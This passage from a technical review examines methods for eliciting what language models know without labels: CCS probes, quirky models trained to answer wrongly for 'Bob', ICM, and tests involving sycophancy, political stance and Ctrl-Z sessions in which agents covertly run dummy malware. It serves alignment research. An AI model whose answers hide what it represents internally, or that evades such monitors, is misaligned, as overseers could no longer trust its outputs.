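| Prompts | Supervised probe | Top component, ordinary | Top component, clustered | CCS, ordinary | CCS, clustered |
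|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 94 | 51 | 81 | 53 | 77 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 85 | 68 | 69 | 56 | 77 |
| Claims, default wording | 81 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 65 |
| Claims, literal wording | 81 | 79 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Claims, professor wording | 81 | 79 | 79 | 76 | 76 |

Random words are the ideal case for cluster normalisation. The probe reads its activation at the random word itself, so $A$ is probably about as large as it can get and the clusters are easy to find. Cluster normalisation recovered most of the lost accuracy, and it usually helped on five other models, at four depths in each.

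The result for Alice's opinion is harder to interpret. With cluster normalisation, CCS gained 21 points and the top component gained one. Laurito and colleagues attribute the gain to the removal of Alice's opinion, but they also report that only a few CCS probes on Mistral-7B followed her opinion without normalisation. Most of the probes that did badly on sentiment must have failed for some other reason, so the clustering probably removed something besides her opinion. On the other models, the gain was smaller than it was for random words, and on Phi-2 the normalised probes did worse than the ordinary ones.

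Cluster normalisation made no difference in the test of prompt wording. Laurito and colleagues ran this test on CommonClaim, a set of true and false claims with many common misconceptions, because they considered too many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous. Accuracy on TruthfulQA also varied too much between probes to support a conclusion. The supervised results help with a question left open by the experiments on Chinchilla, which is whether a better prompt changes the model's verdict or only the salience of truth. The supervised probe scored 81% with every wording, while the top component rose from 66% to 79%. Mistral's own answers didn't improve either, scoring 72% with the default wording, 71% with the literal one and 65% with the professor. Laurito and colleagues conclude that the knowledge feature takes on different qualities with different prompts. A change in salience seems the simpler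 explanation, although the supervised probe could make different errors with each wording and still have the same accuracy.

They say explicitly that the method can't distinguish what a model knows from what a simulated character knows. In the four groups, Professor Smith's verdict flips within every pair, as truth does, even if it differs from the truth on some questions. It therefore cancels in the pair average and never forms a cluster, so normalisation doesn't remove it. The same is true of any other truth-like feature.

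Canavan and colleagues tried cluster normalisation in 2026 on school mathematics problems whose prompts mention a professor's answer, and found no appreciable gain for CCS or for the top component. They did not run it on their other datasets, and judged that it didn't change their conclusions. The simplified model suggests a possible reason, which they did not test. The harm a rival does depends on $C$, the strength of its combination with the answer label, but clustering can detect the rival only through $A$, its strength in the pair average. Averages for mathematics problems may differ mostly by subject or length, and only slightly by the professor's answer. The clusters would then follow subject or length, and normalisation would leave the rival in place.

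### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

One experiment did not reproduce at all. When Alice avoided the topic "company", the ordinary CCS probes of Laurito and colleagues still mostly found the correct topic, and none followed her. They suspect that this is because Mistral-7B is much smaller than Chinchilla. But the wording did lower the models' accuracy on company questions, from 96% to 39% for Mistral and from 97% to 17% for Llama-3-8B. The strongest direction in Mistral's activations still followed the correct topic, even though its answers often did not.

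Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models to study this kind of gap. They fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve yes-no datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a rule that produces plausible mistakes when it contained "Bob". For additions, Bob's rule accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. For reviews, it labels the sentiment positive whenever the text contains a word from a list of positive words.

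If a probe is trained with labels, but only on Alice's prompts, it can fit the labels perfectly by following either the correct answer or the model's output, because the two are the same there. The labels therefore leave a tie, just as consistency does in CCS. Testing the probe on Bob's prompts shows which feature it has learned.

### What changes with depth

The outcome depended on the layer. Early layers gave little signal. In the middle layers, logistic regression trained on Alice's prompts usually kept giving correct answers on Bob's, although the model's output was wrong. In later layers this became less predictable, and some probes followed the output. Mallen and colleagues call the middle-layer finding context-independent knowledge, meaning a representation of the answer that persists where training has taught the model to output something else. They also trained probes on Bob's wrong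 labels and applied them to Alice's prompts, and these probes did not simply follow the output either.

At the final layer, a probe trained with correct labels on Bob's own prompts did nearly as well as one trained on Alice's, so truth is still available in the late layers, alongside the rival feature. Depth changes which of the two a probe trained only on Alice's prompts will find.

The layer results come from a supervised probe, and Mallen and colleagues did not compare the variance of the truth and output features. The results therefore do not establish that truth is more salient than the output in the middle layers and less salient later. Inferring salience from the probe's choice is the circular argument described earlier. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) provides related evidence by measuring the angle between a model's truth directions for statements with and without accompanying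 text. The two directions converge in the middle layers, though never completely. In LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen they separate again in later layers on two datasets, possibly because the text in those datasets conflicts with what the models have learned.

The unsupervised probes were less sensitive to depth. Across all layers and models, CCS and the top component rarely followed Bob's answers, and their accuracy on Alice's easy questions predicted their accuracy on Bob's hard ones well. Mallen and colleagues see this bias towards context-independent knowledge as the main advantage of the two methods. It is evidence that the tie-breaker can favour truth over the model's output.

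The design may have helped, though. Contrast-pair probes read the activation at the answer word, while the fine-tuning trained the models to predict that word from the token before it. Mallen and colleagues warn that activations at the answer word lie outside the fine-tuning data, so Bob's habit may be weak there. The models also had their correct knowledge before a light fine-tuning added the mistakes, which may keep the two more separate than in a model that learned both together.

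### Harder questions

The most demanding test trains a probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions in each dataset and applies it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. Mallen and colleagues score the probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true example above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. On the hard questions, a probe trained on Bob's labels averaged 0.53 and a probe trained on correct labels for Alice averaged 0.87. Probes of these two kinds set the floor and ceiling, and the table gives the percentage of the gap between them that each probe recovered.

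| Probe | Alice to Bob, all questions | Alice's easy to Bob's hard | Trained on everything, tested on Bob's hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89 | 75 | – |
| Logistic regression on the prompt alone | 81 | 68 | – |
| CCS | 66 | 54 | 15 |
| Top component | 66 | 54 | 36 |

The best supervised probe recovered three quarters of the gap, an AUROC of 0.79. The unsupervised probes recovered about half, or roughly 0.71.

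The last column matters most for the case for unsupervised probes. They need no labels, so researchers can train them on all the questions, including hard ones and ones with untrusted answers. Training on all the questions made the probes much worse, even though Mallen and colleagues used correct labels to decide which end of each probe's direction means "true". CCS fell to an AUROC of about 0.58, not far above chance. One likely cause is that the combined data contain both names and both sets of answers, so features that were constant or indistinguishable from truth in Alice's data became rival features. Mallen and colleagues conclude that the two methods "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised".

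Varied wording did similar damage. On Mistral-7B, trained on Alice's easy questions with one prompt template, CCS recovered 67% of the gap and the top component 59%. With a mixture of at least ten templates of different style and syntax, these two unsupervised methods recovered −1% and 6%. Logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%, so the answers were still readable. When every varied text was placed inside a fixed frame that ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct, CCS recovered 52% and the top component 64%. Since the experimenter knows which template each question uses, a natural repair to try would be subtracting a separate mean for each template, which requires no clustering.

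### Choosing the layer without labels

Mallen and colleagues took all the figures in the two comparisons above from what they call the Earliest Informative Layer. To find it, they train a probe at every layer and measure its AUROC on held-out examples of the same kind as the training examples. They then choose the earliest layer whose margin over 0.5 is at least 95% of the best layer's margin. For example, if the best layer reaches 0.90, they choose the first layer that reaches 0.88. They choose an early layer so that the model's output is not yet a strong rival feature.

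The rule needs labels only for the easy questions, a modest requirement in many settings, and it doesn't use the questions one cares about. But it assumes that easy and hard questions behave alike across layers, and Mallen and colleagues describe a case where the rule would fail. A model might never track truth, and instead follow something that agrees with truth on every question people can check. Choosing a layer using checkable questions would not detect this.

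Other work also uses labels to choose the layer. Laurito and colleagues chose layer 24 after preliminary experiments on probe accuracy, and Canavan and colleagues used the layer where CCS performed best on unmodified mathematics problems. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), a study of whether models recognise that a mathematics problem is solvable, reports results from the most accurate layer. Its probes for what a model knows and for what it states both tend to be most accurate in the middle-to-late layers, so choosing the most accurate layer would not necessarily separate the two.

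Rules for choosing a layer without labels still do not distinguish truth from other features. Picking the layer with the lowest CCS loss may select the wrong one, because in the two-feature model the loss is lowest wherever any feature is strongest, whether or not that feature is truth. One could instead look for a layer where a single direction stands out, as Schouten and Bloem do for datasets, but this would not show what the direction represents. Always using the middle layer requires no labels for the model being probed, but the evidence for that choice comes from labelled experiments on other models.

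One can also avoid choosing a layer. Mallen and colleagues combined the outputs of probes at every layer into one list per question, recorded how these lists varied over Alice's easy questions, and flagged any question whose list was unusual by comparison. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average AUROC of about 0.94 with supervised probes and 0.90 with CCS. The detector did clearly worse on the three datasets where the models had hardly learned Bob's mistakes, which suggests that it responded mostly to the change in how the models answered and not just to the name. It needs trusted easy examples as a reference, and it can flag a suspect answer but not give the correct one.

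## Choosing labels by how well they predict one another

Changing the activations leaves the loss unchanged, and a linear probe can still follow any feature that flips within each pair. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) drops the probe and searches over the labels instead. Its method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), labels every claim in a dataset "True" or "False", searching for the labelling in which a pretrained model, one that has only learned to continue text, can best predict each label from all the others. The model then classifies new claims after being fine-tuned on these labels or given them in its prompt.

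### The score

Let $y_i$ be the label on claim $x_i$, and $D$ the whole labelled dataset. To see how predictable $y_i$ is, one fills the prompt with all the other claims and their labels, adds claim $i$ followed by "I think this Claim is", and reads off the model's probability for $y_i$. Mutual predictability is the sum of the logarithms:

$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

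The score that ICM maximises is

$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

where $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts contradictions under a simple rule, for example that two different answers to the same question cannot both be true. The sum runs over ordered pairs, so each contradiction counts twice. Wen and colleagues start with $\alpha = 50$ and lower it to 20 or 30 if the search rejects too many labels.

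### Five claims, two labellings

The example below is an illustration, with invented probabilities. Claims 1 and 2 contradict each other, and so do claims 3 and 4.

| Claim | Facts | Common belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goldfish forget everything within seconds. | False | True |
| 2. Goldfish can remember things for months. | True | False |
| 3. The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. | False | True |
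| 4. The Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon. | True | False |
| 5. Paris is the capital of France. | True | True |

Both labellings are free of contradictions, so logic alone doesn't favour either one. Suppose the model assigns these probabilities to the source of the labels in a prompt: the facts (20%), common belief (5%), someone who always writes "True" (25%) or coin tosses (50%). To predict one label when the other four match the facts, we need only consider the facts and coin tosses, since no other source could have produced those four. The facts have a weight of 0.20, and coin tosses, which produce these four labels one time in 16, have a weight of 0.031. The remaining label is certain to match the facts if they are the source and has a 50% chance of matching if coin tosses are, so the probability that it matches is $(0.20 + 0.016)/(0.20 + 0.031)$, or 93%.

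| Labelling | Probability of each label given the other four | $\mathcal{P}$ | $\mathcal{I}$ | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 93% | −0.35 | 0 | −17.5 |
| Common belief | 81% | −1.07 | 0 | −53.4 |
| All "True" | 94% | −0.29 | 4 | −18.3 |

The factual labelling scores higher because the model gave the facts more weight than common belief. If we swap those two weights, the common-belief labelling scores higher by the same margin.

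The constant labelling has the best mutual predictability of the three, because a run of identical labels is very easy to continue. CCS removes constant labellings by subtracting the mean, but ICM has to forbid them with its consistency rule. The penalty barely does so here, which fits Wen and colleagues' finding that maximising $U$ alone left many contradictions. Their algorithm therefore repairs contradictions directly as well. Without the consistency rule, the search almost always gave every claim the same label on the Alpaca dataset but rarely did so on TruthfulQA. The rule that two answers cannot both be true still permits labelling everything "False". Requiring exactly one claim in each pair to be true would prevent this.

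### The search

With $n$ claims there are $2^n$ labellings, too many to score. ICM uses a search modelled on simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution in order to escape a dead end:

1. Label eight claims at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Draw a claim, whether or not it already has a label, and give it the label that the model finds most likely given the current labels.
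3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try the consistent combinations for that pair and keep the best-scoring one.
4. Keep the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ falls, keep the change with probability $\exp(\Delta/T)$, where $\Delta$ is the (negative) change in the score. The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and is about 1.3 after a thousand steps.

The search revisits earlier labels, so wrong initial labels have a limited effect. When all eight initial labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model dropped only moderately. In the two-feature model of CCS, by contrast, the starting weights determined the outcome. ICM also needs no test labels to decide which group of claims is true, because "True" and "False" already have meanings for the model.

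### Simplicity, with the model as the yardstick

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) explains why a preference for predictable labels is a preference for simple ones. It defines a labelling's coherence as the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to each label, given the labels before it. This sum is the log-probability of the whole labelling, and its negative is the number of bits needed to write the labelling down in a code built from the model's predictions. In the example, the factual labelling takes 2.2 bits, the common-belief labelling 3.9, and a labelling with no pattern 6.

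Mutual predictability is a simplicity prior in which the pretrained model determines what counts as simple, whereas for a linear probe the measure was the length of its weights. The penalties on complex reporters proposed for the problem of Eliciting Latent Knowledge also use simplicity as a tie-breaker. Mutual predictability avoids the weakness of variance mentioned earlier because it depends only on the model's output probabilities, not on how the network scales its internal directions. A feature can dominate one layer's activations and still predict the next label poorly. However, the wording of the prompt, including the name of the concept, directly affects which labelling is chosen.

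ICM predicts each label from all the others, not only the earlier ones, and Qiu and colleagues treat it as a close relative of coherence to which their proofs don't directly apply. In the toy example, with 20 claims of the same kind, the other 19 labels make it obvious whether the labels follow the facts or common belief. The two labellings therefore have almost equal mutual predictability, even though the factual labelling as a whole is still four times as probable.

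Real models are not certain how a concept applies to each claim, and with enough labels this uncertainty matters more than the initial weights. If a model is 95% sure of each factual label but 99% sure of each label for common belief, then common belief has the shorter description beyond 34 labels, even though it began with a quarter of truth's weight. Under mutual predictability, common belief overtakes truth after fewer labels. This could easily happen on hard questions, where a model may be unsure of the answer but quite sure what most people think it is.

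Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee for this kind of simplicity prior when some examples are labelled. Among priors used to penalise long descriptions, the one closest to the process that generates the correct labels gives the best worst-case lower bound on accuracy. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest prior available. They warn that the prior with the best lower bound may not work best in practice, and they have not compared theirs with other penalties. It is only a conjecture that maximising coherence alone is enough without labelled examples.

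The argument is weakest for truth, because pretraining fits a model to what people write, and a falsehood that people repeat consistently may also have a short description. In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions and deliberately wrong but convincing ones to small groups of related maths problems. A model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probability than the honest ones. But relative to their separate probabilities, the deceptive solutions in a group predicted one another less well than the honest ones did, so this measure identified them. GPT-5 invented these errors separately, so they had little reason to agree, but errors that stem from a shared misconception would support one another, and the measure could miss them.

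### Results on standard tasks and on authors' gender

Wen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 base models, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other benchmarks. The task in GSM8K is to judge whether a solution to a school maths problem is correct, in TruthfulQA whether an answer to a question that invites misconceptions is correct, and in Alpaca which of two responses is more helpful and harmless. The fourth task is to identify which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

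| Task | Benchmark or human labels | ICM | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Author's gender | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 | – |

The first column uses the benchmark's own labels, except on Alpaca, where it uses crowdworkers' labels. The CCS figures come from the best layer, chosen with labels, and still trail by 10 to 28 points. Part of that gap may come from using a linear probe instead of the entire model. On the gender task, five human annotators reached only about 60%, so ICM elicited an ability that the model could not have learned from their labels.

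As a control, Wen and colleagues made label sets that were as accurate as ICM's but had random errors. Prompts with these labels always gave worse results than prompts with ICM's labels. ICM's errors therefore seem to follow a pattern that is natural to the model, as one would expect if the search returns the model's own version of the concept.

The claims for larger models became more modest. The 2025 post announcing *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reported that an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku beat its human-supervised counterpart. The later version of the paper used Claude 4 Sonnet, and the two assistants were about equal on average. The ICM assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. With 5,000 training pairs, the reward model (which scores responses during training) did worse on average with ICM's labels than with human ones.

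### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM should fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, and that poem was always the "right" answer. The prompt asked only which poem was better. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, ICM did no better than guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM cannot bring out a concept that isn't salient to the pretrained model.

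The test is a useful control, since a method with access to the answers would have passed. The search presumably settled on another predictable labelling, such as preferring the better poem, because nothing in the prompt points to the sun. The failure probably does not mean that the model has trouble spotting the sun, since a capable model should find the next label easy to predict once enough labels follow the rule "prefer the poem with the sun".

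Unlike this private preference, truth matters to a great deal of ordinary text, and the prompt asks for it by name. The failure on poems is therefore weak evidence about whether ICM would find truth. ICM could still miss it, because the serious rivals to truth are also common in text. They include what most people believe, what an expert says and what sounds authoritative, and the word "True" can introduce any of them. The poem test had no such rival, and its failure was easy to recognise because the experimenters had the labels and accuracy was at chance. A labelling that followed common belief would be harder to recognise as a failure, because it would be right on most questions and wrong on the ones where an independent check matters most.

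### Attempts to reproduce it, and cheaper methods

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026), ran the published code with settings that the original team confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the gender task it reached about 65%, then fell to 60%. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but finding the peak requires correct labels. Other researchers told them of similar problems. The method is also slow, because each step needs a pass through the model for every claim labelled so far. Labelling 256 examples with the larger Llama took hours on four high-end chips.

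They then tested simpler methods that keep some of ICM's ingredients:

- Random few-shot prompting puts a few examples with random labels in the prompt. This alone recovered 53–93% of the gap between a prompt without examples and one with many correctly labelled examples.
- Bootstrapping feeds the model's predictions from one round into the next round's prompt as examples. Combined with the consistency rule, it recovered 83–100% of the gap.
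- Fine-tuning repeatedly on labels from the combined method recovered 91–99% of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on correct labels.

On Alpaca, a prompt with one randomly labeled example scored within one percentage point of prompts with correct labels. Any method that shows the model the format of the task would do well there, so the Alpaca results are weak evidence about how ICM chooses between concepts.

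Wen and colleagues regard mutual predictability as the most important part of their method. Shrivastava and colleagues credit bootstrapping and consistency instead, and their mentor wrote under the announcement that he had become "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". Another researcher who replicated the work pointed to consistency and to words such as "truthfulness" in the prompts. Bootstrapping picks each label by its probability given earlier labels, so it tends to raise mutual predictability anyway. The dispute is therefore mainly over whether a compute-heavy search for the labels that maximize mutual predictability adds anything.

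The TruthfulQA result has a more serious problem. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the code groups answers by their correct labels in the benchmark and requires every answer in a group to receive the same predicted label. If the model recognises one answer in a group as plainly wrong, it therefore labels the rest correctly too. Wen and colleagues had taken precautions against accidentally training on the labels, including rerunning the method on a copy of the data without them, but the groupings still contain some of the label information. The 90.9% is therefore not a fully unsupervised result, and comparing it with CCS on that dataset is unfair.

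When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained around 10 percentage points. The simple unsupervised methods gained less or nothing, and some fell to 50–55%. They did not test ICM at this size. They also built a linear probe based on mutual predictability, which did about as well as CCS. They explain that for a linear probe, mutual predictability amounts to seeking a wide margin, much like the confidence term that CCS already uses as a tie-breaker.

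Qiu and colleagues offer another procedure that needs less computation. It redraws one answer at a time given the others and can handle free-form answers. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 GSM8K problems, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round again requires labels. In early trials the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow set that was coherent but wrong, so Qiu and colleagues now draw half of the samples using only the initial prompt. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei apply ICM to moral judgements, where people disagree about the right labels and a coherent but unwanted answer would be even harder to recognise.

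Shrivastava and colleagues call their test conditions idealised. The classes were roughly balanced, every question had an objective answer, and no common feature was more salient than the correct one. When Canavan and colleagues added strong rival features, bootstrapped prompting lost accuracy too.

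## Tests on mathematics, politics and toxicity data

Farquhar and colleagues looked for a natural dataset on which CCS would return the beliefs of a political group, but did not find one. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues built harder tests from features that already cause problems in language models, including sycophancy (agreeing with an opinion stated in the prompt), political bias, and confusion between kinds of offensive comment. They tested prompts as well as probes, so their results also help show whether the failures are related to how a probe breaks ties.

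### Prompts, probes and ceilings

Canavan and colleagues consider a user who has many hard questions without labels, a much easier set with labels, and a pretrained model without instruction tuning. The user doesn't know which rival features the hard questions contain, how many of the claims are true, or whether every question has an objective answer. The models are Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and they judge each claim without writing out any reasoning.

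| Method | Labels it learns from | Truth score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | none | log-probability of one answer word minus that of the other |
| Random few-shot prompt | random labels on a few examples | same |
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompt | the model's own earlier predictions | same |
| Random probe | none | contrast difference projected onto a random direction |
| CCS, top principal component | none | contrast difference projected onto the direction found |
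| Easy-to-hard probe | correct labels on an easy dataset | same |
| Ceilings (a prompt and a probe) | correct labels on the hard questions | as for other prompts and probes |

The easy dataset consists of Marks and Tegmark's statements that one number is larger than another. It may not be ideal, since a commenter on *How well do truth probes generalise* found that, in LLaMA-2-13B, probes transferred better among datasets of factual recall than to or from these comparisons. In preliminary experiments on mathematics, Canavan and colleagues added more of Marks and Tegmark's datasets and got similar results.

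Canavan and colleagues use labels to choose the layer. They also use them to orient each unsupervised probe, as Burns and colleagues did.

### A professor's answer, odd punctuation and changed tense

The first test uses GSM8K, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. The prompt shows both solutions and claims that the first is more correct than the second. The experimenters pick one of the two at random and add one feature to it:

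- Sycophancy: the prompt says "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is" and gives that solution's number.
- Punctuation: the solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops.
- Tense: the solution is in the past or future tense.

None of these features indicates which solution is correct. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy with the professor, compared with the unmodified problems. Most stayed within 5 points with the punctuation, and most stayed within 2 with the changed tense.

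The professor gives his opinion as a number, whereas Alice, the film critic in the earlier experiments, gave hers in the same word as the answer label. The label here is "True" or "False", so a probe can track the professor's opinion only if the model has computed which solution he agrees with.

But a professor's opinion is also evidence. In the earlier study of bootstrapping, Shrivastava and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama judged single GSM8K solutions with about 61% accuracy when its prompt contained randomly labelled examples, and about 68% with correctly labelled ones. If the model's own reading is right 68% of the time and it expects a professor to be right 90% of the time, the odds favour the professor by more than four to one when the two disagree. The model cannot tell from the prompt that the experimenters chose the professor's answer by coin toss. A method that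 follows the professor may therefore be reporting the model's best estimate of the truth, even though the experimenters have made that estimate less accurate.

### Political statements and news comments

The other two datasets already contain rival features, so none had to be added. LIAR contains statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, each with a label for factual correctness and an uncorrelated label for political stance. The prompt claims either that the statement is politically left-wing or that it is factually correct. Civil Comments contains comments from news sites, and the prompt claims either that a comment is toxic or that it is sexually explicit. In both datasets, only the wording of the claim indicates which feature a method should look for.

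| Dataset | Prompt asks about | Labels that the methods matched | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR | political stance | political stance | none |
| LIAR | factual correctness | political stance | ensembles of principal components |
| Civil Comments | toxicity | toxicity | none |
| Civil Comments | sexual explicitness | toxicity, about equally or more | bootstrapped prompting |

The ensembles, which combine many principal components, avoided the rival on LIAR but not on Civil Comments, and bootstrapped prompting did the reverse. No method avoided the rival on both datasets.

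On Civil Comments, each feature determines whether a specific claim is true ("this comment is sexually explicit" or "this comment is toxic"), but neither is truth in general. The result therefore shows that a method can fail to track the question asked even when the answer is plain in the text, which is a more basic failure than missing a fact the model doesn't know.

### Training sets with mostly true or mostly false claims

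The class-balance formula given earlier implies that the variance of truth falls to zero when the claims in the training set are all correct or all incorrect. An earlier post, *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, showed that unequal numbers of correct and incorrect claims can make CCS perform worse in practice. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct GSM8K solutions in the training set from 0% to 100% and tested how well each method ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones. Compared with a balanced set, CCS and the top component did significantly worse when trained on only correct solutions, but as well or better when trained on only incorrect ones.

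Canavan and colleagues call this surprising, and the formula can't explain it, because it treats the two extremes alike. In a forum post about the study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues give another reason to expect trouble. Mean subtraction gives the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts the same average. If every correct answer is "no", a linear classifier therefore has the same average output on the two groups it has to separate. With a convex loss, such as logistic regression's, it can do no better than give every text the same output.

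This argument is about labelling the training questions, though, and the test only asks for a ranking of new ones. A probe that wrongly calls half of the incorrect solutions correct can still have found the truth direction, provided that the model's belief varies among them. The class-balance formula leaves this variation out because it assumes that truth moves every activation by the same amount. Suppose instead that correct solutions lie around $+m$ with standard deviation $s_c$, and incorrect ones around $-m$ with standard deviation $s_w$. With a share $\pi$ of correct solutions, the variance along the truth direction is

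$$4\pi(1-\pi)\,m^2 + \pi s_c^2 + (1-\pi)s_w^2$$

If $m = 1$, $s_c = 0.2$ and $s_w = 0.8$, the variance is 1.34 for a balanced set, 0.64 for a set of incorrect solutions and 0.04 for a set of correct ones. Training on incorrect solutions keeps about half of truth's variance, while training on correct ones removes nearly all of it. Such a difference in spread is plausible because some wrong solutions contain an obvious error and others a subtle one. Comparing how much a supervised probe's scores vary within each group would test this conjecture.

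The same expression suggests that imbalance does less harm when the model is poor at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. If the two groups are bell curves of equal width and the best threshold sorts 68% of solutions correctly, the difference between the groups accounts for only about 18% of the variance. For a model that classified every solution with high confidence, that difference would account for nearly all the variance, and a one-sided set would remove nearly all of it. Good results on lopsided data with an 8-billion-parameter model may therefore not carry over to a more capable one.

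### Malicious commands

The more realistic test of imbalance, called Ctrl-Z, uses command-line sessions of AI agents. In each session, an agent built on GPT-4o mini either carries out a system administration task honestly or uses the task as cover for downloading and running a dummy malware file. There are 3,438 sessions of ten steps each, about two-thirds of them safe, and the training and test sessions share no tasks. Safe sessions make up 50%, 99% or 100% of the training set.

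When 99% or 100% of the training sessions were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It is trained only on comparisons of numbers, so the balance of the sessions can't affect it. It reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the smaller one, where CCS reached 0.75 with a balanced training set.

*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) on the same experiments, attributes the poor scores on balanced data to salient features such as answer length. According to the paper's appendix, safe and malicious sessions have similar lengths. Both statements can be true, since a rival feature only has to vary from one session to the next, even if its average is similar for safe and malicious sessions. But the length explanation isn't backed by a measurement of how strongly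 length shows in the activations.

The scores may be inflated because 58% of the safe sessions, and none of the malicious ones, contain at least one command written by a weaker model. In the experiment that produced the sessions, a security protocol sometimes replaced a suspicious command with one from this model. A detector that identified the weaker model's commands perfectly and used no other information would have an AUROC of $0.58 + 0.42/2 = 0.79$. There is no evidence that any method did this, but a score of 0.75 is not clear evidence that a method detected malice.

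An imbalanced training set can even help when the examples are labelled. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares balanced training with training that adds many negative examples. On a dataset of spam emails, the extra negatives raised the average AUROC of the best probes by 0.045 with 1 to 10 positive examples, but the gain disappeared with 50 to 150. A labelled probe can use the extra negatives because their labels are part of its training, while for CCS they mainly shift the averages that mean subtraction removes.

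Canavan and colleagues suggest labelling the training set roughly with a weak classifier, such as a zero-shot prompt, and resampling it to balance those labels. They note that this could fail for the same reasons as the other methods. On LIAR, for instance, if the prompt's labels followed political stance, resampling would balance the stances. By the class-balance formula, that would give the rival feature its largest possible variance.

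### Questions without a right answer

A third challenge mixes GSM8K solutions with normative political claims, for example about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and undecided about the politics. Canavan and colleagues measure this by the share of the variance of the scores that comes from within the mathematics questions:

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G) + \tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}$$

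Here $G$ is the set of scores on GSM8K, $P$ is the set of scores on political claims, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are their averages. Relative confidence is 50% if both sets have the same average and variance, and 100% if every political score equals $\mu_G$. With the 70-billion-parameter model, some methods ranked the mathematics solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%.

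CCS failed here by sorting questions into mathematics and politics. If that difference separates the two sets' averages by 4 and each set has a variance of 1, relative confidence is only 10%. The company feature in T5-11B was a similar accident. Canavan and colleagues concede that the mixture is unrealistic. Bootstrapped prompting failed by classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct.

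### Combining many probes

Canavan and colleagues tested two remedies. Ensembling rests on the hope that even if the most salient feature is not truth, one of the other salient features is. Consensus weighting, which uses no labels, works as follows:

1. Take 128 or 256 probes, either random directions or the leading principal components.
2. Label the training questions with one of them.
3. If these labels agree with the current ensemble on more than half of the questions, add the probe with weight 1. Otherwise add it with weight −1, so that probes pointing in opposite directions don't cancel.
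4. Repeat with the remaining probes, and use the weighted sum of their scores as the truth score.

With random probes, this procedure should mostly strengthen whichever feature is already salient. In the two-feature model with a rival twice as strong as truth, about 70% of random directions sort the questions by the rival. Step 3 aligns these probes with one another, so their contributions add up. The probes that follow truth agree with this growing ensemble on only half of the questions, so their signs are arbitrary and their contributions largely cancel.

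The other version of ensembling weights the probes by their performance on the easy questions. It takes each probe's AUROC on the number comparisons, subtracts 0.5 and applies a softmax with a temperature of 0.1. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 then gets $e^4 \approx 55$ times the weight of a probe at chance. If one probe out of 128 reaches 0.9 and the rest are at chance, that probe gets 30% of the total weight. Probes along high-variance directions also produce larger scores, which gives them more influence than their weights alone would. Canavan and colleagues tried rescaling all the probes to equal variance, but this lowered accuracy with the professor.

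Only ensembles of principal components avoided tracking political stance on LIAR. They failed on Civil Comments. On the mixture of mathematics and politics, the easy-weighted ensemble ranked the mathematics solutions worse than other methods did. Canavan and colleagues conclude that ensembling helps against some rivals to truth but is not reliable.

### Mixing in easy labelled questions

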